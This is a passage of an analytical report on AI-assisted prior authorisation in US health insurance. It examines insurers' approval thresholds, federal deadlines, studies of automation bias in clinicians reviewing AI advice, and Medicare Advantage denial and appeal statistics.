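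An approve-only design satisfies the rule that a clinician must decide denials, but it leaves the insurer free to choose the approval threshold. In 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated EviCore, a Cigna company that works for insurers covering about 100 million people. Its algorithm can approve a request but not deny it, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Former employees said that EviCore could still raise or lower the number of denials by moving the threshold, which some insiders called "the dial". It could send every request that scored below 95% to review if it wanted more denials, or only those below 75% if it wanted fewer.

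In the worked example, suppose the approval threshold is 0.75, and 1,000 of the 7,500 automatic approvals have scores between 0.75 and 0.95, averaging 0.85. Raising the threshold to 0.95 sends these 1,000 requests to clinicians. If the scores are calibrated, about 150 of the requests don't meet the criteria, so an accurate reviewer would refuse those and approve the rest. A higher threshold can therefore prevent unnecessary treatment. It can also produce wrong denials, each signed by a physician, if the reviewers are hurried or the guidelines are poor.

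The investigation gives reasons to worry about EviCore's motives. Under some contracts, the company kept part of the savings on care. Former employees said that when EviCore needed to show clients larger savings, it sometimes adjusted the algorithm without telling them. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said that changing the number of manual reviews didn't appear to break any standards, but he found the payment arrangements troubling. Cigna replied that EviCore used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care", and that the algorithm developers work separately from the reviewers. Aetna, one of EviCore's clients, said it never automates denials based on medical necessity. These replies could all be true even if EviCore adjusts the algorithm to change how many requests get manual review.

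ProPublica also reported the case of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old former welder in Ohio with a failing heart. EviCore twice refused to authorise a heart catheterisation, which typically costs about $3,500, and later approved a stress test that costs about $315. Cupp died of cardiac arrest about 36 hours after the test. Three of the four cardiology experts the reporters consulted thought the catheterisation was appropriate, while the fourth would have chosen the stress test. The cost rule counts only the money saved by such a refusal, not any harm to the patient.

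### Federal deadlines and the 2027 interface

Clinicians also have to review the requests in their queue on time. The federal rule CMS-0057-F gives Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven days to decide any other. An extension can lengthen the seven days to 14, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*. The deadlines do not apply to drugs or to insurers that sell plans on the federal exchanges.

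If the 10,000 requests in the example arrive every week, the insurer needs 7.5 full-time reviewers without the mandate and 12.5 with it, assuming a 40-hour week. With fewer reviewers, the queue would grow every week until the insurer missed its deadlines. Most insurers currently seem to have some time to spare. MedCity News (2026) reports KFF's finding that the median response to a standard request in 2025 took about one day. But most requests end in approval, so this median is a poor guide to how long patients wait when a clinician has to consider a denial.

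The rule's larger effect on the pipeline begins on January 1, 2027, when insurers must start offering a prior authorisation interface, a standard connection between their computers and those of doctors' offices. CMS requires the interface to list the services that need authorisation, identify the documents each one requires, and carry the request and the response. The insurer must respond by approving the request, denying it with a specific reason, or asking for more information. The exchange plans that are exempt from the deadlines must also build the interface.

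The interface could move much of the completeness check into the doctor's office. Before sending the injection request, the doctor's software could look up the insurer's requirement for therapy notes and attach them. More complete files should mean more automatic approvals and fewer denials for missing paperwork. The rule doesn't require an instant decision, so an insurer can use the interface and still have a clinician decide each denial.

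Only one in ten insurers is completely prepared for the deadline, and most are struggling to connect their systems and adapt their workflows, according to a survey reported in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026). Insurers have also agreed on a voluntary standard for what an electronic request should contain. It covers most medical services, and insurers will adopt it gradually from the same date (Thornton, 2026, *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*). In April 2026, CMS (2026) proposed extending electronic requests and shorter deadlines to drugs. Its briefing slides give October 1, 2027 as the proposed date for adding drugs to the interface.

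### Outcomes that may escape the mandate

The routing rule above has only two results, but the interface allows a third, a request for more information. Software can usually send one without a clinician, unless a state law also covers delay. This could be the best response for the sciatica patient, because asking why therapy stopped might produce the missing explanation within a day. It also lets an insurer withhold approval without technically denying the request.

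In Chen and colleagues' simulator, the letter that asks for more information gives a deadline for replying. If the doctor misses such a deadline, an insurer might dismiss the request or deny it as incomplete. The patient then has no authorisation, although nobody has decided whether the injection is medically necessary. A mandate that covers only denials for lack of medical necessity wouldn't require a clinician at any point in this process.

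Suppose the insurer in the worked example treats 400 of the 1,000 confident denials as incomplete files, which saves its clinicians 80 hours. If 5% of these cases are errors, the same rate as in the other denials, 20 patients who meet the criteria must rely on their doctors to reply in time.

Missing paperwork is a common reason for refusal. EviCore told ProPublica that it most often denies requests because doctors leave out necessary information. A lawsuit against Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor, alleged that the company had set its fax machines to accept only five to ten pages and then denied longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and settled for $13 million in 2022 without admitting fault. An upload limit or a strict completeness check could cause similar denials in an automated pipeline, though the case didn't concern AI.

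The insurance industry's own promise leaves room for AI to deny some requests without a clinician's review. An AHIP slide deck, quoted in Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025), rules out such denials only when they are "based on medical necessity".

Software can also persuade a doctor to change the request before anyone decides on it. TechTarget describes Cohere's "nudges", some of which flag missing information while others recommend alternatives, such as performing a procedure without a hospital admission. Accepting a good suggestion saves everyone time, but a doctor who expects a refusal may accept a poor one, and the insurer's records will then show an approval of the cheaper service.

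### What the log has to contain

An insurer needs a log of all this to show that it followed the rules. The Colorado General Assembly's act requires AI systems to produce and keep "documentation, audit logs, and model-governance records", but doesn't specify what these must contain. The act's other requirements imply several of the entries below, and the rest would help an auditor tell whether a reviewer examined the case or only signed the decision.

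| Entry in the log | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Documents the software read and passages it extracted | Whether the system used the patient's own history, as Colorado requires |
| Versions of the model and the coverage criteria | Whether the insurer applied its published policy |
| Score and the thresholds in force that day | Why the request went to a person, and whether the insurer had moved the dial |
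| What the clinician's screen showed, and which pages they opened and when | Whether the clinician saw the evidence before deciding |
| Clinician's name, qualifications, decision and finding on each criterion | Whether a competent professional approved the denial, as Colorado requires |
| Every notice, including requests for more information | Whether requests ended without a decision |
| Results of appeals and resubmissions | How often the model and the clinicians were wrong |

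The score also needs a clear definition. A log entry of "0.95" could be the probability that the request meets the criteria, the probability that the insurer would have approved it in the past, or the model's confidence in its reading of one scanned page. Humpherys and Jones recommend that developers state what each output means and check that no step between the model and the decision loses information about the patient's risk. For the smudged therapy note, the log would have to keep both possible readings and their probabilities.

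With these entries, an auditor could see that Dr Lee never opened the clinical notes. The auditor could also compare her decisions with the software's recommendations across thousands of files to see whether she disagreed more often when she had read the notes. The log should include automatic approvals too, because a model may have granted some by assuming facts that aren't in the files.

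## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A human-approval mandate prevents wrong denials only if reviewers notice them. In the worked example, reviewers catch either 20% or 80% of the model's errors, but both figures were invented. Researchers have measured how people respond to wrong AI advice, mostly in medicine, and their results cover almost that whole range.

Automation bias, the main reason people miss a machine's errors, leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing something the machine didn't flag. Dr Lee made both when she accepted the recommendation to deny the injection and missed the therapist's note, which the software's summary left out.

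Gaps in a summary may be especially hard to catch. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, explains that the reader has to notice what is missing, whereas a false statement is there on the page. Human review can still be very effective. In notes made by speech recognition, it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

In a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey attribute automation bias to how people divide their limited attention. If they are right, even an excellent clinician who has 600 files to finish in a day will check them poorly.

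### The closest experiment to prior authorisation

No published experiment seems to have tested whether prior authorisation reviewers catch a model's mistakes. According to Stanford researchers quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, insurers have not even shared how long reviewers spend on the files they deny.

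The closest available evidence comes from food assistance. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for SNAP, the federal programme once called food stamps. Like an insurer's coverage criteria, SNAP's eligibility rules include thresholds, required documents and exceptions. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could choose how many were wrong, from none to 21.

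On average, the suggestions raised accuracy from 49% to 70%. But on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one and about 19% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% to 30%, although only four questions were in this group.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65% of the hard questions right. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with an inaccurate chatbot about as often as with an accurate one. An insurer whose reviewers behaved like this could report a reassuring override rate even though the overrides had little to do with the model's errors.

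Insurance clinicians might do better than these caseworkers, who advise applicants but don't decide their cases. Only 4% of the caseworkers were very familiar with the material, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Although 37% failed a demanding attention check, those who passed were not significantly more accurate. The caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on each question, close to the 48 seconds Dr Lee had for each file.

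### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors in clinical trials have the relevant training but typically diagnose a patient from a short description, while an insurer's reviewer checks a long file against a written policy. Both have to decide whether to trust a plausible recommendation about a patient they have never met, so reviewers probably share the doctors' tendency to defer. The size of the effect may differ, because doctors in a trial have more time per case and no employer that benefits from a particular answer.

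*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which researchers in Pakistan randomly assigned 44 physicians to two equal groups. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while the researchers had planted errors in three of the other group's six. The group with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Its leading diagnoses were also 18 points less accurate.

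These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, reasoning scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of that fall reflects the loss of good advice. The trial also can't show how much the course helped, since everyone took it, but the errors still misled doctors after 20 hours of training. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, but an insurer's reviewer may have no choice about seeing the AI's recommendation.

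Doctors are better at rejecting wrong advice when the evidence for it looks weak. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI system's answer to each one and the sources it cited. The physicians rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

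In 48 cases, the physician had initially been right and the AI was wrong. When no source seemed to support the AI, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomise how convincing the sources were, so the second group may have contained harder questions. Still, the result is worrying for prior authorisation, where a wrong denial can come with real extracts from the policy and the notes.

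Other studies found much less harm. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, doctors made 1,680 diagnoses before and after seeing a model's advice. They corrected 25.9% of the diagnoses and never changed a right answer to a wrong one. In a trial of AI-assisted pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting wrong AI advice caused harm in only 0.2% of observations. But that is a share of all observations, including those in which the model was right. If a model errs once in 200 cases, reviewers could accept every error and harm would still occur in only 0.5% of cases.

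The best evidence against strong automation bias in ordinary practice comes from a clinical study, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, which found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had received an AI assessment and those of doctors who hadn't. But those doctors also saw their patients, who could correct a mistake in person. An insurer's reviewer doesn't have this check unless they telephone the treating doctor.

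### Experience and specialist knowledge

In the best-known earlier experiment, a 2023 study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment, which tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm.

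| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right advice, then wrong advice | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI, then false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7%, 19.8% | 63.3%, 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, 24.8% | 60.0%, 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3%, 45.5% | 63.3%, 63.3% |

In both studies the most experienced readers were the least swayed by wrong advice, though in the mammogram study even they got fewer than half of the cases right when the advice was wrong. The aneurysm study had only 30 readings in each cell, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune. Specialist knowledge also seems to help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

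These findings give some support to Medicare Advantage's requirement that reviewers have expertise in the relevant discipline. But years of experience made little difference among the SNAP caseworkers, perhaps because knowing the rules matters more than seniority. If so, an experienced physician could still defer too readily to the AI when applying an unfamiliar coverage policy.

### Reviewers who trust the machine too little

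Besides automation bias, people also make the opposite mistake of ignoring advice that would have helped them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless someone could correct these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case to a person alone or to the AI alone than to a person assisted by AI. The August 2026 version of the paper keeps that conclusion.

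According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar described a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Showing the radiologists its output did not improve their accuracy on average.

Language models at first produced a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

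*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate gain. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This shortfall was clearest in tasks that involved making decisions, which is the kind of task a reviewer does when denying a request.

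More recent trials show doctors gaining more from AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. Its system compared the doctor's reasoning with the AI's and discussed the differences. Clinicians scored 82% or 85% with it, depending on whether they or the AI went first, against 75% with conventional resources. The researchers credit the system's design for the larger gain, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. In the newer trial it averaged 87%, not significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores.

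Better tools have reduced the waste, but people still tend to favour their own view. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that participants kept giving weight to their initial assessments even when the AI was often more accurate. One exception is *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, in which students with a model did better than both the model alone and students without it.

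Most of these trials used models that newer ones have replaced. This matters less for the planted-error trials, which mainly measure how people respond to a given mistake. A stronger model will make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be more convincing.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations one group saw were wrong. An insurer's model should make far fewer mistakes, but when wrong denials are rarer, a smaller share of the reviewer's suspicions are justified. Suppose a reviewer becomes suspicious of 80% of wrong denials and 10% of correct ones. The table shows how often the suspicion is justified across 1,000 proposed denials.

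| Share of denials that are wrong | Wrong denials that look suspicious | Correct denials that look suspicious | Suspicions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row, but when only 1% of denials are wrong, 93% of the reviewer's suspicions are false alarms. A sensible reviewer would therefore overrule the software only when very sure, and would miss more real errors as a result.

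Habit makes this worse. Among the SNAP caseworkers, agreeing with the chatbot more often in the past slightly increased the chance of agreeing again. Reviewers also get little feedback on their mistakes, because they learn that a denial was wrong only if somebody contests it and the insurer tells them the result. Even good feedback may not be enough. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions".

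Laboratory studies can therefore overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary work. Researchers include many problem cases because they would otherwise need enormous samples. For example, half of the mammograms selected for *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) came from women with cancer, a far higher share than in routine screening. The researchers chose this share partly to study how high prevalence itself affects radiologists.

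### When overriding the model lowers accuracy

The earlier cost example assumed that reviewers never approve a request the model was right to refuse. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on its proposed denials, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct denials that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Accuracy after review is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

which is higher than *a* only when

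*f* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

If 95% of the model's denials are correct and the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer overturns fewer than 4.2% of the correct ones. If 99% are correct, the limit falls to 0.8%, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct denials that the reviewer could overturn.

The reviewer in the table's middle row, who acts on every suspicion, fails this test. Of 1,000 proposed denials, the model got 950 right. The reviewer reverses 40 wrong denials but also approves 95 requests that don't meet the criteria, so the number of correct decisions falls to 895. The caseworkers similarly scored 76% with chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate, far lower than if they had copied every suggestion.

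Accuracy is the wrong measure if the two errors do different amounts of harm. At the earlier figures of $10,000 per wrong denial and $1,000 per wrong approval, the model's 50 wrong denials do $500,000 of harm. After review, there are 10 wrong denials and 95 wrong approvals, which do $195,000 of harm. Adding $50,000 for the 1,000 reviews brings the total to $245,000, still less than half of the original $500,000. A one-sided mandate can therefore lower accuracy and still protect patients, provided that wrong denials are much worse than wrong approvals.

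### Which remedies work?

The simplest proposal is to have reviewers reach their own view before they see the AI's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that this can reduce over-reliance, but it hasn't reliably improved overall results. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to judge either before or after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who judged first scored 3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points higher to 7.6 lower). On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points lower, which was statistically significant. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, making people start the task before seeing the AI's advice didn't significantly improve their overall performance either.

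These experiments measured performance when the advice was usually right, so they could fail to show the benefit of a method that helps with wrong advice but makes people slower to accept good advice. Judging first does not always protect against wrong advice, either. All of Chanda and colleagues' physicians had committed to an answer first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct ones. Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could anchor on the clinician's answer. When the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An insurer using this method should generate the model's recommendation before the clinician enters anything, then hide it until the clinician has recorded their findings.

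Explanations have mixed effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to receive no AI advice or one of three kinds. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

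But the reasoning didn't clearly help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they gave the AI's answer about 30% of the time with either format. The benefit probably came from accepting good advice more often, and from the advice being slightly more accurate. Radiologists did worse with a list of five possible diagnoses, choosing the AI's wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. An earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm from biased AI advice.

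All these formats added an explanation to a verdict. Green suggested showing reviewers the evidence and withholding the verdict instead. Agarwal and colleagues provide indirect support for this, having found that more information about the patient improved radiologists' performance on average, while the AI's prediction did not. For the sciatica patient, the insurer could put the therapist's notes beside the policy's exception and leave out the recommendation to deny, though this would help only if the software found the right page.

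Warning physicians with ratings from other models has produced one of the clearest gains. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One randomly assigned group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light also depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as the first, and a green light on a wrong denial could make the reviewer even less careful.

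Planting test files with known errors in the ordinary queue would measure how often reviewers catch errors. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but none of the trials described here tested this.

The evidence for lighter caseloads is also indirect. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* warns that time pressure and mental load can make errors harder to detect, particularly when an explanation has already framed the problem. But the physicians in the Pakistani trial had 12.5 minutes per case and still followed bad advice. A reviewer with 48 seconds probably needs more time, though that may not be enough.

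A second reviewer could help if the two people work independently. Suppose each catches 40% of wrong denials and either can approve the request. Both would miss an error 36% of the time, so together they would catch 64%. If both read the same misleading summary, they will tend to miss the same errors and the gain will be smaller. In the Cigna case described earlier, a second doctor upheld the wrong denial of Nick van Terheyden's blood test. Adding a second reviewer also increases unjustified approvals. If each wrongly overturns 10% of correct denials, together they would overturn 19% if their mistakes are independent.

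## What do denial and appeal records show?

Medicare Advantage plans already needed a clinician to review medical necessity denials, so their records show what still goes wrong under a human-approval mandate. The records can't show how many more mistakes plans would make without the mandate, because it applies to every plan. Routine federal figures also don't indicate whether software was used in a decision.

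### Four million denials

Insurers send CMS yearly totals for each Medicare Advantage contract, which usually covers several plans. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses these totals. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of all requests, up from 6.4% in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, leaving about 3.6 million unappealed. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000.

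The totals combine different services, so they can't show whether insurers deny spinal injections more often than scans. A denial rate also depends on how many requests a plan handles. The last column of this table multiplies KFF's figures for four insurers.

| Insurer | Requests per member | Denial rate | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
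| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times Elevance's, but members of the two companies' plans faced about the same number of denials. Elevance may require authorisation for more services that it nearly always approves.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The overturn rate covers only denials that patients appeal, so a rate above 80% doesn't prove that most denials are wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 100 denials, patients appeal 12 of them, and the insurer reverses 10. The overturn rate is 83%. If the appeal results are correct, 10 of those 12 denials were wrong, but nobody has re-examined the other 88. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 10%, if all 88 were right, to 98%, if all 88 were wrong.

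In general, if *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *v* is the overturn rate, the share of wrongful denials lies between

*av* and 1 − *a*(1 − *v*).

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, these limits are 9% and 98%. The gap between them is always 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appeals, so the overturn rate doesn't affect it.

The true figure is probably well below 98%, because people have more reason to appeal when their case is strong. Even the lower limit is uncertain, because a reversal doesn't always show that the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document. If the sciatica patient's doctor sends the therapist's notes only on appeal, the insurer may have been right to refuse the first time.

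### The inspector general's audit

A better way to find the error rate is to examine a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Fifteen of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers listed every denial they had issued in the first week of June 2019, and the inspector general drew a random sample that included 247 eligible prior authorisation denials. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules checked the files, and physicians read the medical records in cases that depended on medical necessity.

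The inspector general estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). The method somewhat favoured the insurers, because one physician could find a service unnecessary, but a panel of three had to agree to count it as necessary.

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, called the sample "extraordinarily small" and noted that it raised concerns about only 33 requests, according to a legal commentary co-written by Pandya. The confidence interval already accounts for the sample's size, and even its lower end means that one denial in 11 was wrong. A more serious limitation is that the sample came from a single week in 2019. Wrongful denials were also rare as a share of all requests. Insurers denied about 5% of requests in 2018, so a 13% error rate among denials would mean roughly one wrongful denial per 150 requests.

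Appeals corrected few wrongful denials. The inspector general estimated that 2.8% of denials were wrongful and reversed within three months, about a fifth of all wrongful denials. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrongful denial that somebody appealed, so the main problem was that most people didn't appeal.

The audit also gives some support to KFF's point about missing documents. Insurers reversed nearly 6% of all their prior authorisation denials on appeal in 2018, about twice the 2.8% in the audit. Some of those reversals may therefore have followed new evidence, but the audit's estimate is imprecise (1.4% to 5.7%) and leaves out reversals that took longer than three months.

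Many of the wrongful denials came from insurers' own criteria, which were stricter than Medicare's. In one case, a medical director refused an MRI scan for a 91-year-old with sciatica and worsening back pain because the patient had not first completed six weeks of treatment. Medicare's national rule on MRI scans has no such requirement, and the panel found the scan necessary. Requiring a clinician to decide denials would not have prevented this one, because the medical director was a clinician. Since 2024, CMS has restricted insurers' use of stricter criteria, so the error rate may have changed.

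Other insurers asked for documents they didn't need or already had. One refused a $3,674 Botox treatment for incontinence, saying it lacked records of the patient's previous use of the drug, although the doctor had sent them with the request.

The inspector general separately sampled refusals to pay for care patients had already received, and estimated that 18.1% were wrong. Most errors in the sample came from staff who overlooked documents or misread rules, or from badly programmed software. One programming error may have affected 163 other payment requests, while a reviewer who overlooks a page usually harms one patient at a time.

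### Care after a hospital stay

Overall denial rates can hide large changes in one type of care. For *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, while its denial rate for care in facilities after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7%.

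| Denial rate, 2019 and 2022 | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4%, 12.6% | 43.6%, 71.4% | 53.7%, 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1%, 6.3% | 55.4%, 51.3% | 57.3%, 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8%, 19.7% | 39.3%, 48.1% | 61.7%, 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its review during this period. In early 2021, one of its committees considered a model that approved some requests automatically and left the rest for staff. The committee's minutes record that testing had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The company attributed the increase to evidence the original reviews had missed. The Senate staff note that clinicians still made the denials, but those who used the model denied more requests.

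This is the most direct evidence in these records that software can raise the number of denials without issuing any itself. It doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong, because the model may have helped clinicians find valid reasons to deny.

The documents also don't show that automation caused the rise in the table. UnitedHealthcare moved its post-hospital reviews to naviHealth, the company behind the nH Predict model, at about the time of the rise. But Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for nursing facilities fell slightly. The pandemic complicates the comparison too, because Medicare and some insurers temporarily relaxed their admission rules for these facilities.

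Insurers can also influence reviewers without software. In late 2021, Humana gave its reviewers training on long-term acute care hospitals, and one presentation stressed that these hospitals were a "high cost intervention". Humana's denial rate for them rose from 49.5% in 2021 to 61.4% in 2022, though it had been 57.3% before the pandemic. CVS tested a model designed to maximise approvals and found that it threatened profits by approving cases CVS thought it should deny.

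In June 2024, the HHS inspector general collected prior authorisation requests from 19 insurers that cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that these insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the denials they appealed. If the reversals were correct, at least 17% of all denials were wrong.

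NaviHealth handled half of the post-acute care requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials. UnitedHealth, naviHealth's parent company, reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. When insurers reverse nearly all appealed denials, the initial reviews were probably poor or based on incomplete files.

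More expensive facilities had much higher denial rates but lower overturn rates. UnitedHealth denied 71% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 66% for inpatient rehabilitation, MedCity News (2026) reports. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that, across the 19 insurers, appeals overturned 36% of denials for long-term acute care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. An average stay in 2023 cost traditional Medicare $43,000 in a long-term acute care hospital, $24,000 in inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 in a nursing facility, according to KFF. The pattern fits the earlier argument that the cost of a review does least to deter denials of expensive care, but it could also arise because fewer patients need the most intensive facilities.

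The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, says in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* that these findings quantify concerns doctors have raised for years. Doctors' views on the role of AI are weaker evidence than their reports of denials and delays, because a doctor knows that the insurer refused a request but usually can't tell whether software recommended the refusal.

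### The first metrics insurers had to publish

The federal rule CMS-0057-F required the insurers it covers to post their 2025 prior authorisation results on their websites by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) uses results from 14 large insurers with about 71 million members. The marketplace figures below are for plans sold on HealthCare.gov.

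| Type of plan | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed standard denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| Marketplace plans | 18% | 16% | 43% |

Medicare Advantage's 12% denial rate can't be directly compared with the previous year's 7.7% because the two were calculated differently. The earlier figure divides all denials by all requests. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of requests this time, so KFF weighted each reported denial rate by membership. If two insurers had equal membership and the 2024 figures for UnitedHealth and Elevance, their average denial rate would be 8.5% weighted by membership but 6.4% weighted by requests, because Elevance has three times as many requests per member and denies few of them. The new figures also leave out smaller insurers.

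The differences in overturn rates are also hard to interpret. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested this may encourage plans to review first appeals more carefully. Medicare Advantage's higher overturn rate could therefore reflect more careful review of appeals rather than worse initial decisions.

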